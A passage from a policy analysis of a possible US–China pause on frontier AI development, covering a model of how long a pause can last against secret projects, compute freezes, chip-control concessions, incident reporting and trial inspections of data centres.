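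As the time to catch up shrinks, inspectors need a higher chance of finding a hidden project each month. Monitoring therefore costs more, and eventually cancels out everything the countries gain by pausing.

| Secret project starts after | Months needed to catch up | Monthly chance of discovery needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12.0 | 3.2% | 1.64 |
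| 6 months | 10.3 | 3.7% | 1.49 |
| 12 months | 8.6 | 4.5% | 1.30 |
| 18 months | 7.1 | 5.4% | 1.04 |
| 24 months | 5.7 | 6.7% | 0.70 |

The pause can hold for up to 18.9 months, after which its value falls below 1, the value of racing. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could hold for at least 31.8 months, but if it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause. A one-month delay in restarting after a discovery would shorten the limit to 14.8 months. If both countries did the same safety research and could verify it, the pause would be safer and therefore more valuable, and the limit would rise to 25.5 months.

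Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the 18.9-month figure is not a forecast. Governments might also demand more certainty. A 32% chance of discovery may deter a government that weighs the odds, but if China cheated anyway, it would have a 68% chance of escaping discovery.

Other assumptions may overstate the danger. Gan counts China as successful once it passes the frozen American frontier. But in the model, if the United States noticed nothing and restarted after 36 months as planned, it would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

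The AI Futures Project's *Introducing Plan A* expects a secret project to need more than ten years, partly because it counts the time to a decisive advantage rather than the time to pass a frozen frontier. It also assumes a much smaller project, while Gan assumes that China could secretly run its whole research programme. With a tenth of the compute, China's own research would be about 32% as fast (√0.1), and the formula above would give about 20 months instead of 12. Inspections that missed a project would therefore still help if they forced it to stay small. The project may take longer than 20 months, because the formula assumes that copying takes no compute.

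### What this means for the length of a pause

A one-year pause, renewable if monitoring works well, fits within Gan's limit. Plan A's pause from 2035 to 2040 would last more than three times as long as that limit, and the moratorium in *A Narrow Path* would last nearly 13 times as long.

The inspection rules would have to get stricter over time. A treaty that gave inspectors a year to find any secret project would set a deadline just short enough at the start of the pause. But a project that began a year into the pause could overtake the United States in 8.6 months, so inspectors could meet the deadline and still find it too late.

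The most direct remedy would be to stop adding chips. In Gan's model, the time China needs to catch up shrinks only because compute grows, so freezing the number of chips would keep that time constant. Better training methods could still shorten it, but inspectors could detect new chips much more easily than new methods. Chipmakers and cloud companies in both countries would strongly resist a freeze.

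Plan A would let compute grow while limiting new training methods, but a secret project can easily copy methods and can't easily copy chips. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that limiting compute instead would be easier to enforce. For a pause of several years, limiting compute also looks safer, because it wouldn't depend on either country destroying the other's data centres in a crisis.

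### What Beijing might want in return

Relief from chip controls is the most obvious concession. IFP's *The H20 Problem* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" and reports him saying that money never was the company's problem. American officials have bargained with chip access before. In 2025, they promised to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China as part of a deal to secure rare-earth magnets, according to The Spokesman-Review.

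The American objection is that China would use the chips to catch up. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that sales of Nvidia's H200 help Chinese companies make up for their lack of compute when they train frontier models. More chips would also make a pause harder to enforce. In Gan's model, if China had as much compute as the United States but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and no pause would hold at the normal cost of monitoring.

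Washington could reduce this risk by supplying chips only to inspected data centres, and only for running existing models. Beijing might find that offer less attractive, especially since it has been holding up H200 imports to help Chinese chipmakers. It might prefer access to chipmaking tools, which would be a bigger concession for Washington because China could keep using them after a pause collapsed.

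Beijing would also want an equal part in writing the rules. Before the September talks, a post by the state broadcaster CCTV set out two principles that the Center for American Progress treats as a possible basis for discussion. The first is that both sides should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition, and the second is that Washington should show that its rules bind American companies too. The post also raised the possibility of joint testing and regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

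American officials may worry that Beijing would treat chip controls as mere competition and demand that they end first. The Center also expects Washington to consult its allies before it seriously considers joint controls with China. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A deal between presidents would be quicker, but a later president could withdraw from it more easily, which would make it less valuable to Beijing.

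A third possible concession is a share of the benefits. Under Plan A, people everywhere could use the resulting models, and companies in several countries could reach the same level. *Introducing Plan A* argues that this would appeal to China because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The same tie gives American companies a good reason to refuse, and the AI Futures Project expects strong opposition from the leading developers, whose research would become public.

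A narrower offer could cover only safety methods. The Center for American Progress recommends that both countries publish their research on keeping AI aligned and under control, but it warns against sharing other technology, citing China's record of taking foreign intellectual property. It argues that publishing some safety research could help the United States even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers might use that research to make their models safer.

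Because the United States leads in AI, it can offer China an enforced tie. That offer would be worth much less to China if it caught up, so the United States could get a worse deal by holding out.

### Smaller agreements that could come first

Reporting AI incidents would be the easiest place to start, because neither side would have to slow down. Trump and Xi have already agreed to set up a channel for it. The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and let Chinese officials ask questions. The governments could then agree on which events to report and how quickly. Neither could be sure that the other was reporting everything, but a country that hid an incident would look bad if the incident later became public.

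A rule on recursive self-improvement would restrain companies more. Kokotajlo suggests limiting research and development to 20% of a company's compute and reserving the rest for customers. This would slow development without stopping it, since a company with 100,000 chips could still use 20,000 of them for research, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months. Inspectors could measure the share more easily than they could tell whether a person or an AI had designed the next model, though they would still have to spot research disguised as work for customers.

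The United States could adopt such a limit at home and then invite China to match it, which is the order Kokotajlo now prefers. He expects Chinese companies to slow down too, because they follow American ones closely. They could still narrow the gap, so Washington would probably want to set a date to review the limit.

The two countries could also test inspections before agreeing to a pause. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out their monitoring methods. Two years later, their governments ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of such tests. For AI, each country could open one data centre to the other's inspectors and secretly start a small training run among the centre's ordinary work. The inspectors would then have to work out when the run began and which chips it used.
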